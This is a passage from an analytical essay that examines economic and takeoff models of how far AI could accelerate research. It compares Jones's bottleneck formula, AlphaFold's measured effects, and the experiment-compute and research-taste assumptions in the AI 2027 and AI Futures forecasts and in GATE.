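AI can also take tasks over from people. Let h be the share of today's human research tasks that people keep, N the number of times more productive machines become, γ the share of all tasks that machines do today, and s their share of spending. Jones's general formula is

speedup = [N^(−b) × s × (1 − h(1 − γ))/γ + h(1 − s)]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

At θ = −1, b is one half. The first term inside the brackets covers the tasks that machines do, including those they have just taken over, and shrinks as machines improve. The second covers the tasks that people still do, and shrinks only when machines take over more of them.

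Suppose machines take over every human task but get no better than they are today, so that h is 0 and N is 1. Progress is then 2.25 times as fast, the same figure as before but for a different reason. A fully automated laboratory would get four times as much done per dollar as one with no machines. Today's laboratory, where machines do half the work, already gets about 1.8 times as much done, so full automation would multiply its output per dollar by 2.25. If machines did only as much per dollar as the people they replaced, full automation would gain nothing.

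Very large speedups need both changes at once. The table gives the ceiling at θ = −1 when AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it does. The first four rows are Jones's cases, and the last two apply his formula to a laboratory where half of today's machine tasks, such as running microscopes and accelerators, still cost as much as they do now.

| Tasks that become free | Unaccelerated share r | Ceiling | Ceiling if money cannot buy more of the remaining work |
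|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18 | 4.3 |
| Half of machine tasks and all human tasks | 1/6 | 36 | 6 |

Jones's 225-fold ceiling therefore requires infinitely productive microscopes and particle accelerators as well as infinitely productive AI. If equipment that AI does not improve takes up a sixth of the budget, the ceiling falls to 18, and it is only 36 even with no human tasks left. Jones notes that the multiples would be harder to reach in this case, but his large figures leave out this correction, which matters a great deal for a forecast about experiments.

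### The threshold for tenfold progress

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress towards some goal ten times as fast. This is roughly how much economic growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution. The formula shows how much of the human work AI would have to take over. With infinitely productive machines and θ at −1, a tenfold speedup requires

1/(2h/3)² = 10

which gives h = 0.47. AI has to take over about 53% of today's human research tasks, and if it takes over fewer, no amount of intelligence is enough. Jones applies this to Amodei's forecast. Millions of AI geniuses in a data centre would not bring tenfold progress if more than half of the human tasks needed hands, instruments or patients.

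Just above the threshold, AI would have to be extraordinarily productive. The requirement falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | How many times more productive machines must become for tenfold progress |
|---|---|
| 50% | Impossible |
| 55% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 116 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 100% | 4.4 |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than exceptional performance on a few of them, so an AI that does every task fairly well is more useful than one that does half of them perfectly.

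The figure of one half depends heavily on θ. At θ = −0.5, which Jones also tries, AI would need to take over only about 30% of human tasks. At θ = −0.2 it would not need to take over any, because making machines perfect at the tasks they already do would speed up progress 11-fold. At θ = −1, the threshold rises from 53% to 78% of human tasks if half of today's machine tasks stay as costly as before. The higher figure is probably the better one to use when applying Jones's threshold to a field full of expensive instruments.

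### Mathematics, medicine and the share of tasks

Jones expects the speedup to differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, thinking makes up nearly all the tasks, so a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. Experiments are a large share of the tasks in drug development and particle physics, so progress there might speed up only modestly. The formula shows how wide the gap could be. If the work that AI leaves untouched takes 2% of spending in one field and 50% in another, the ceilings at θ = −1 are 2,500 and 4. (Slow fields would then hold back the economy as a whole, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck".)

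In the 2026 seminar, Jones counted machine learning among the fields where all the work happens on a computer. That makes its tasks easier for AI to do, but the chips that run the experiments cost money, so AI research may still have a substantial r.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a rough count of the tasks in medical research that take more than abstract reasoning. From a US government list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, it judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six (43%), including writing papers and grant applications. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes, as well as four of the five most important tasks on the list.

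The 43% falls short of Jones's threshold, but not by a safe margin. Some of the eight remaining tasks, such as planning and directing studies, involve no physical work, and an AI that could work with people over several months might do them. Adding two tasks would raise the share to 57%. But the 43% counts every task equally, while Jones's formula weights tasks by their cost, and preparing samples may cost a laboratory far more than writing grant applications.

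Jones would rather measure the share directly, by testing AI on every step of real projects. He cites PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps. The best AI in 2025 could do 21% of them. A comparable test for drug development would have to include work with cells and animals, which most AI benchmarks leave out because it is slow and expensive to grade.

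### Matrix inversion and the case for strong bottlenecks

Jones bases his choice of θ = −1 partly on his own earlier estimate of how research team members' contributions combine, and partly on informal arguments. One is that many projects fail if a single part fails, just as a rocket with 98% of its parts working does not fly. This shows only that θ is zero or lower, because at θ = 0 a missing part would also make the rocket fail, yet improving the other parts could speed up the work without limit.

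Jones bases his main argument on the effects of past machines. If making one important research task vastly easier does not cause progress to explode, he reasons, θ must be well below zero. Economists rely on regressions, which require inverting matrices. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take Jones a lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up to match. In the seminar he admitted that progress in economics is hard to measure, but said that it did not seem ten times faster. He made similar points about telescopes and microscopes, noting that the nature of dark matter is still unclear and many diseases still have no cure.

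A career contains about five million working minutes, so the computer does that task about five million times faster. Suppose calculation once took a tenth of an economist's research budget. The next table uses Jones's formula to show how much faster progress would be if tasks that take up different shares of the budget became five million times cheaper.

| Share of the budget | θ = −1 | θ = −0.2 | θ = 0 |
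|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 41 | 2,200 |
| 90% | 99 | 43,000 | 1.1 million |

The first row applies to regressions. Economists would perhaps have noticed a nearly fivefold speedup in their field, so the example is some evidence against θ = 0. But economics has no agreed measure of progress, and nobody could tell a speedup of 1.2 from one of 1.8 over several decades. Matrix inversion therefore cannot show whether θ is −1 or −0.2. For an AI that takes over most of the work, progress would be about a hundredfold if θ is −1 and more than ten-thousandfold if θ is −0.2.

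The table also shows why the gain from automating one narrow task is a poor guide to the gain from automating most tasks at once. Even at θ = −1, making a tenth of the work almost free speeds up progress by only about a quarter, while making nine tenths almost free speeds it up a hundredfold. Each tenth that AI takes over speeds up progress more than the one before, because the money and people it frees are spread over fewer remaining tasks. So we would expect a long record of powerful tools with small effects whether or not a large speedup eventually follows. Epoch AI draws the same inference as Jones from earlier software tools and laboratory equipment, but calls the evidence on bottlenecks low in quality.

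Past automation does support a different worry, which is that new tools can create new human tasks. Computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet according to Bronwyn Hall, an economist whose comments Jones cites, people still do a high share of the important work. A faster detector produces more data for somebody to interpret, and a better model leads to more experiments. If AI has the same effect, h will fall more slowly than a count of today's tasks suggests.

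Not all economists use Jones's value of θ. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) also uses a task-based model, to study whether AI leads firms towards radical or incremental inventions, but it combines the tasks at θ = 0, which sets no ceiling.

### AlphaFold and drug design

Jones's other example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Finding a single structure could once take a laboratory months or years and cost about $100,000. In July 2021 DeepMind released about 365,000 predictions for free, and a year later it had covered more than 200 million proteins. Jones accepts that this was a huge achievement, but does not expect it to make cancer drug discovery ten times faster, because so many experimental steps remain.

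*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares research on proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with research on proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which a prediction added little. After AlphaFold's release, basic research on the first group grew by 15 to 40% relative to the second. Early drug research, measured by the number of tests of whether candidate drugs bind to these proteins, showed no relative increase over the next three years, though the estimates are noisy and leave out much of the work that drug companies keep private.

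After AlphaFold, structural biologists went on determining protein structures by experiment at the same rate as before, and used its predictions to make the work easier. By early 2024, more than half of those using the usual X-ray method on a protein unlike any already solved started from an AlphaFold model. One reason to keep experimenting is that AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a particular molecule attached. Habit may also play a part, as Hill and Stein acknowledge, since these scientists have spent their careers learning the experimental methods.

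One of their examples shows how a prediction can lead to more laboratory work. The biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how zebrafish eggs recognise sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a sperm protein whose role nobody knew, and Pauli's team guessed that it joined two others to contact the egg. The team then had to run experiments to test the guess.

Other evidence on medicine is similar. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, reports on a second study, which found that research building on AlphaFold had moderate and mixed effects on patents and clinical articles, often no larger than those of other leading work in structural biology. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), writing for the team that built AlphaFold, say that it has accelerated science. Their claim is consistent with the growth in basic research on proteins, and it does not contradict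 Jones, whose claim is about finished drugs.

These studies support Jones's view of AlphaFold, but they are weak evidence about θ. Determining structures was a tiny part of the cost of developing a drug. If its share was one thousandth, making it free would speed up drug development by 0.2% at θ = −1, and making it five million times cheaper would speed up development by only 1.5% at θ = 0. A small effect was therefore likely with or without strong bottlenecks. The period studied is also too short to settle the question, since a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from first research to approval. The stronger evidence is Hill and Stein's finding that basic research responded within three years but early drug work did not. This suggests that a protein's shape is not of much use to a drug designer until somebody establishes what the protein does in a disease, which AlphaFold does not do.

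### A budget without a clock

The model measures progress per dollar and leaves out how long anything takes, so waiting matters only if it is counted as a cost. In a study of ageing in mice, for example, the months of waiting might account for 10% of the spending, on cages and food, but 60% of the time. Measured in dollars, r is 0.1 and the ceiling on progress per dollar at θ = −1 is a hundredfold, while measured in months, r is 0.6 and the study can finish at most 1.7 times as fast. Both limits could hold at once, because a funder could pay for many more mouse studies side by side and get far more results per year, even though each result took nearly as long as before.

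Half of the gain in Jones's formula also comes from moving money to the tasks that AI leaves undone. Moving money doesn't help when the remaining task is waiting for tumours to grow back, or when a disease has only a few hundred patients. In such cases, Jones's ceiling of 225 falls to 15 and his ceiling of 4 falls to 2 (see the last column of the earlier table).

The assumption of fixed prices matters for a similar reason. Jones defends it by noting that research is only about 3% of the economy. That is a good reason to expect research not to change the price of electricity, but a weaker reason to expect the prices of specialised inputs to stay fixed. If AI freed money in every biology laboratory in the same year, the laboratories would compete for the same technicians and patients, and each dollar would buy less. Jones accepts that prices could shift if AI overcame the bottlenecks. Prices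 could also fall if AI helped engineers build cheaper instruments.

The model also leaves out "stepping on toes", so doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress. With the exponent of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, AI would have to take on 68% of human tasks, rather than 53%, to speed up progress tenfold. Jones's multiples also describe the initial speedup, which fades if ideas get harder to find.

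Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption of fixed prices and models AI research at a developer with fixed numbers of human researchers and chips. Tadepalli again finds that the tasks left to people set a ceiling on research output. If θ is about −0.64, as in Tadepalli's calculations, and people still do a tenth of all tasks, output could reach at most about 370 times what those people would produce without AI. Making AI more efficient, so that the same chips do more work, brings research closer to the ceiling but does not raise it. Making AI capable of more tasks raises the ceiling but spreads the same chips over more work, so neither improvement can replace the other.

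Jones's laboratory can buy as many machines as it can afford at today's price, so its main limit is the range of tasks they can do, whereas Tadepalli's developer cannot buy more chips. Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates that AI is probably becoming capable of new research tasks fast enough for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement without more chips. It is less certain whether efficiency is improving fast enough, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. But Tadepalli counts only the chips that run the AI researchers, not the chips that run their experiments, so the 49% assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments does not hold back progress.

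## Takeoff models: experiments as something computing power buys

An experiment in AI research is a computation. To test a new training method, a researcher trains one small model with it and another without it, then compares the two. The compute this uses is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. A company can move those chips to another test in minutes, and with twice as many chips it can run about twice as many tests. People who forecast how fast AI would improve AI therefore represent experiments in their equations as "experiment compute", which a company can increase by spending more money.

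This simplification leaves out some of the waiting time. A test on 1,000 chips for ten days counts the same as one on 10,000 chips for a day, although the second finishes nine days sooner. It also leaves out changes in how much computing power a useful test needs. Some methods can be shown to work only in models close in size to the best ones. If the best models grow tenfold, each such test needs ten times as much computing power, and the same chips can run a tenth as many.

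The forecaster Eli Lifland tried another approach in early 2024. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he simulated a pool of individual experiments, each with its own value and preparation time. In the simulation, AI shortened every stage except the run itself. They found the approach promising but did not have time to develop it, and their later models count compute instead.

### Davidson's model of 2023

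Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built an influential early model of this kind in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Its central quantity is

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

where software efficiency is how much capability developers get out of a given amount of computing. Doubling either one has the same effect on how capable the AI is.

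The model runs in a loop, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in AI research, from 20% up to all of them. That share, the compute that runs the AI researchers and the compute for experiments together determine research input. An idea production function then turns research input into software efficiency, which raises effective compute again. With S for software efficiency and R for research input,

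R = F(human researchers, compute running AI researchers, experiment compute)

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

Experiment compute is thus one ingredient of research alongside thinking. Davidson also divides research on computer hardware into tasks that AI gradually takes over. The two kinds of research pay off at different speeds, however. A better training method can go into the next model, while a better chip adds nothing until factories have made it in large numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this delay as their reason for concentrating on software. (The economy-wide model GATE builds on Davidson's.)

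With Davidson's own values, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and software then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the model predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It also gave a 65% chance that, once AI did all the research, software progress would keep accelerating without more chips, typically raising effective compute 100- to 1,000-fold. Later forecasts are mostly about the period after AI takes over the research, which Davidson did not design the main model to cover.

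### A hundred times the coding, five times the progress

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional company hands its AI research over to AI. The takeoff forecast behind it begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as the company's best engineer and finishes tasks thirty times as fast. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run thirty copies for every human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding would then be about a hundred times faster, but progress in AI software only five times faster.

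The gap exists because somebody still has to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to test next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the fivefold figure by listing ways nearly free coding would let a company get more out of the same chips, guessing a range for each, and multiplying.

| Effect of nearly free coding | Estimated speedup of software progress |
|---|---|
| Giving all the chips to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
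| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs beforehand and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |
| All together | 5.8 (90% interval 3.4 to 10) |

The first row needs explaining. Today a team given all of the company's chips instead of a fifth of them might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and would go about five times as fast. The company would then gain by concentrating its chips on one project at a time.

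All the gains in the table come from getting more knowledge out of each hour of computing. So the fivefold forecast assumes that cognitive labour can replace much of the experiment compute. If the only change were that coders wrote the same experiments faster, the gain would be much smaller.

### From 25 to 2,000

The next milestone is an AI that also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. Extending the list of savings to this AI gave a speedup of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They relied instead on two survey estimates, 26 and 24, and settled on 25.

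The estimate of 26 starts from asking six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. Their median answer was 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who thinks thirty times as fast with the same chips has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. Progress would therefore be about seven times as fast (30 × 22%).

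Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied this by three for having thirty times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halved it because copies of one AI think alike. They based the factor of 2.5 on estimates from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The friends' median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. A real company has a mixture of researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of 6.25, which is half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

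The estimate of 24 comes from a 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that each colleague had thirty AI copies working thirty times as fast. Their estimates of how much this would speed up AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average because about half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the copies would not speed up. They then multiplied the result by 2.5.

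The same five people also estimated each gain separately, such as the gain from debugging experiments before running them. The product of these estimates was about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. This casts some doubt on the fivefold figure for coding, which also comes from multiplying separate guesses.

The surveys are small, but a bigger sample would not solve their main problem, which is that the same answer can fit different values of the bottleneck parameter θ. The following table shows CES functions with different values of θ, all fitted to the answer of 40% of the speed with a tenth of the compute.

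| θ | Speedup if thinking goes 30 times faster | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | none |
| −0.2 | 7.1 | 208 |
| −0.4 | 6.5 | 22 |
| −1 | 5.1 | 6 |

The answer supports a five- to eightfold speedup from faster thinking, whatever the value of θ. It cannot show whether the ceiling is 6 or 208, because nobody asked what would happen with a thousandth of the compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the larger multipliers another way. The eight researchers attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste, out of a total gap of 6.25 between the best and the median researcher. The next milestone, a "superintelligent AI researcher", is by definition two such gaps above the best human. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, and 10 times 25 is 250. For an AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task, Kokotajlo and Lifland judged another factor of eight reasonable, which gives 2,000.

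| Milestone | Speedup of AI software progress | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (or none, with 15% probability) | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The middle columns are medians with very wide ranges. The 80% interval around the 95-year median runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

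### Amdahl's law and better experiments

Critics objected that, by Amdahl's law, work AI leaves as slow as before would stop the multiplier long before 250.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply by imagining an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two. But if the chosen experiments were ten times as informative, researchers would learn far more than twice as much from each month of work. The limit applies only if researchers keep doing the same tasks, and better research might consist of different ones.

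Good taste in choosing experiments reduces the number a result requires, so the unaccelerated share r in Amdahl's formula shrinks even though no single experiment gets faster. How far it can shrink depends on how many of today's experiments are wasted. If researchers now run ten experiments for each one that teaches them something, perfect selection from the same list would make them at most ten times as productive. A larger gain would require experiments that nobody has thought of yet.

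Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that better choice of experiments alone could improve on the best humans by a thousandfold or more. Their evidence is that research taste varies widely among people, with no sign of levelling off at the top. They compare the limit to the depth of an ocean seen by a caveman from the beach, and speculate that a thousand Earths would contain somebody with about ten times better taste than the best researcher alive. Their scenario reaches a multiplier of a million by 2035, though they say this matters little to the story. The lack of a visible limit among several thousand researchers is weak evidence that the limit is a thousand times higher.

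### Fixed chips and the time to train a model

In Forethought's March 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Davidson start from the point where AI does all AI research. They hold the number of chips constant and ask whether software progress could keep accelerating anyway, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

Whether software progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If returns are above one, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Making software a thousand times more efficient takes ten doublings, or 40 months if each takes as long as the first. It takes 25 months with returns of 1.2, 13 with returns of 2, and 10 with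 returns of 4.

According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's estimate was 2 in 2022 and about 1.2 by 2025, and their own is about 4. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute a recent method needs to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses new abilities that the old methods could not reach with any amount of compute. They compare this to chess, where billions of years of study would not make Magnus Carlsen as good as the best computer programs.

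This arithmetic has no separate term for experiments. If chips for experiments are scarce, doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the amount of research, so the returns have to be lowered. Forethought treats that shortage separately, using the CES function whose ceiling is 32 when θ = −0.2 and the weights are equal.

Training adds a further delay, because most software improvements have no effect on what AI can do until somebody trains a model with them. Ord discusses Eth and Davidson's response that better software also shortens training. Suppose a training run takes three months and software becomes ten times as efficient. The company can train a model with ten times the effective compute in three months, or repeat the old training run in nine days. It can also split the gain by training a model with about three times the effective compute in four weeks. Faster cycles therefore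 bring less improvement per cycle.

Eth and Davidson do not assume that training can keep getting shorter forever. The 2025 takeoff forecast leaves out the time training takes. It fits 95 years of human progress into two months, which is too short for a company with three-month training runs to train even one new model.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since corrected this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a simulation of the leading company's training run to their model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead also allowed for unknown steps that might have to happen in sequence. In a quarter of his simulations, the period from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts must last at least six months.

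### Experiment throughput and research taste

That newer model dates from December 2025, and it gives experiments an equation of their own. Let K be experiment compute and L coding labour from people and AI, both set to 1 today. They combine into experiment throughput X, the amount of experimentation a company gets through in a month:

X = [α K^(0.65θ) + (1 − α) L^(0.5θ)]^(1/θ)

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. Ten times the compute yields about 4.5 times as much experimentation, and a hundred times as many coders do ten times as much work. The developers' median for θ is −0.155, which means throughput has a ceiling no matter how much coding AIs do. They are very unsure how high that ceiling is, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 for the speedup from unlimited coding.

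Research taste enters in the next step. With T for taste and S again for software efficiency,

growth rate of S = k × T × X × S^(−β)

Because T (taste) is outside the brackets, it multiplies the experiments' output. Doubling the value of each experiment therefore doubles the speed of research, however scarce compute is. If the developers had put taste inside the brackets, as a better kind of labour, the shortage of compute would have limited its effect, as it does for coding.

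The next table shows how much difference this makes if throughput has a ceiling of 20, about the middle of the developers' range on a logarithmic scale, and the number of chips stays fixed. In the middle column of speedups, every researcher has the taste of today's best researcher in a thousand, which makes the average experiment 3.4 times as valuable.

| Coding labour | Speedup with today's taste | With the taste of the best human researchers | With experiments ten times as valuable |
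|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 2.1 | 7.3 | 21 |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 | 13 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.1 | 21 | 61 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 68 | 200 |

With these values, 100 times as much coding makes AI software progress only about twice as fast, compared with five times as fast in the 2025 forecast. Even unlimited coding produces a hundredfold speedup only if each experiment also becomes five times as valuable.

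The AI Futures Project reports that, with Lifland's values, its median date for a superhuman coder became about five years later when it replaced its old timelines model. About one of those years came from adding experiment compute, which the old model had left out. Two came from expecting less help from AI before that date, partly because the old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

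### How far taste can rise

The model extends taste beyond the human range by assuming that researchers' taste is lognormally distributed, so each additional standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. In the December version, this factor is about 1.5, because the best researcher in a thousand, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, until it approaches an assumed upper limit.

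The forecast relies more on this extrapolation when the throughput ceiling is lower. A hundredfold speedup requires taste about four standard deviations above the median if the ceiling is 20, which is slightly beyond the best existing researchers, and more than nine if the ceiling is 2. Fewer than one person in a billion billion would be more than nine standard deviations above the median, so observing people cannot show whether such a researcher would choose experiments 50 times as well as the median researcher.

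A survey with 12 responses offers a little evidence about the human range. An extra standard deviation of research taste seemed to be worth about as much near the top as in the middle. To estimate how fast AI climbs the scale, the developers looked at how quickly it has passed through the human range on other measures. The AI Futures Project has since cited preliminary results from a direct test by P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks where the right answer could be checked.

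A more basic objection is that taste may itself depend on experiments. Researchers learn which ideas tend to work by seeing experimental results, and what they learn goes out of date as methods change. If AI learns taste the same way, it needs a steady supply of new results, and a shortage of experiment compute would also slow the growth of taste. In the model, taste depends only on effective compute, so better software raises it even if the company runs no more experiments than before. This seems to me the weakest assumption in the forecasts of several hundredfold.

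The developers call the most explosive outcome a taste-only singularity, in which better taste speeds up progress without extra chips or coders. If taste rises in proportion to S^m and throughput is fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Progress then accelerates if m is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

With Lifland's December values, progress on fixed chips sped up in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before, which puts m at about 0.8 times β. In August 2026 he raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how far the best researchers surpass the median researcher. Those two changes alone would lift m to about 0.9 times β. Kokotajlo's estimates would lift it to about 1.2 times β if everything else stayed at Lifland's December values. In the model,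 whether progress on fixed chips speeds up or fades can therefore depend on moderate differences in estimates of taste, which nobody has measured well.

### Forecasts that moved within a year

In December 2025 the model, with Lifland's values, gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%. He thought AI would also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out, and that companies with plentiful AI labour would turn to research that needs less computing power.

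Forecasts of when coding will be automated have moved back and forth. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues gave dates of January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Some of this instability comes from the model's complexity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with eight. Changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do is easier than the last, could move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In August the developers added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on programmers' productivity and the other on company revenue, partly to reduce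 the forecast's dependence on this parameter.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of that below 4%. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They have not settled what was wrong with the model.

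The estimate also provides some evidence about experiments. If half of ordinary AI progress comes from larger training runs, and AI did not speed up that half, software progress must have become about 2.4 times as fast. This is above the bottom of the developers' interval for the throughput ceiling, so either the lowest ceilings are wrong or AI has begun to improve the choice of experiments. But a 2.4-fold speedup is consistent with a ceiling of either 20 or 200. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns had appeared, but if the ceiling is 20 or more, we would not expect to see much of either yet.

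### Chips for researchers and chips for experiments

A company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast gives the researchers 5% of the chips. The AI Futures Model divides compute among training, experiments and automated coders in shares the user sets in advance. A company could do better by moving chips to whichever use was limiting its progress, so fixed shares may overstate the bottleneck.

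Tadepalli, whose model counts only the chips for researchers, treats AI's range of tasks and its efficiency separately because the usual equations add up research labour in a single unit. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires the returns on both range and efficiency to exceed one. The estimates are 3.45 for range and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is barely above the threshold.

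Adding experiments could remove that margin. With θ set to zero, the survey answer behind the *AI 2027* forecast implies that doubling cognitive labour on fixed chips multiplies research by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. If the same held in Tadepalli's model, the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.64, and the explosion would need better taste or more chips to continue. This correction is rough because past data on efficiency already reflect some growth in experiment compute. The uncertainty about efficiency itself is even larger. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of Tadepalli's simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

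### Experiments that chips cannot buy

Takeoff models leave out some of the physical work behind AI itself. The AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power from a projected trend, so AI that designs better chips or builds factories faster has no effect on that growth. Halstead corrects for this manually by capping the length of the takeoff at two, five or ten years in most of his simulations.

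The models have no equation for experiments in other sciences. Their final milestones describe AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, though the developers translate skill at AI research into general skill only very roughly. Such an AI could propose drugs, alloys and reactor designs and simulate some of them on the same chips. Testing an alloy for slow cracking under load would still take a furnace, a testing machine and perhaps a year. In that laboratory, K would stand for furnaces and testing machines, which a company cannot reassign in minutes. A 2,000-fold speedup in AI software would not by itself add more of them.

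## Economy-wide models: how gains in separate fields combine

Economists use models of the whole economy to estimate how much faster technology overall would improve if, for example, AI software improved 2,000 times faster but the testing of new alloys went only twice as fast. Takeoff models don't cover this question. In the economists' models, fast progress in one field can make up for slow progress in another, but a slow field can also hold the rest back. Physical experiments rarely appear in these models by name, so their effect on the results depends heavily on how each model combines fast and slow fields.

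### GATE: more workers but no new medicines

Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025. Its three modules form a loop. The first turns investment into effective compute, through more chips, better chips and better algorithms. The second turns effective compute into work. Training larger models lets AI do more kinds of task, and running more copies provides more "digital workers" to do them. The third combines these workers with people, buildings, machines and, optionally, a fixed resource such as land, to produce the world's output. Part of that output pays for more chips and more AI research. An imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximize consumption over time.

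GATE represents research only in its first module, as spending. The planner can spend on software research, which makes every existing chip more useful, or on hardware research, which improves only new chips. The money could pay for programmers, training runs or test batches of chips, and the model does not distinguish between them. The test batches are the closest thing in GATE to a physical experiment.

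GATE omits productivity growth from technologies other than AI, so it includes no research outside AI, such as drug discovery or clinical trials. This omission makes its growth forecasts too low. The model treats a laboratory technician's work as ordinary labour, like bookkeeping, which AI can eventually do given enough computing power. Epoch AI acknowledges in its introduction to *GATE* that AI would probably need robots and other equipment for such work. Leaving out robots makes the forecasts too high.

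*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, the world economy may grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50 to 70% of tasks. These forecasts are high even though the default bottleneck parameter θ is −0.65, which means that the tasks left to humans hold output back.

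Fast growth is still possible because a limited gain can arrive quickly. The ceiling formula for task-based models implies that making 30% of tasks free at θ = −0.65 raises the output of labour at most 2.5-fold, if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Five years of 20% annual growth would produce the same increase. After that, growth would slow unless AI kept taking over more tasks, as it does in GATE.

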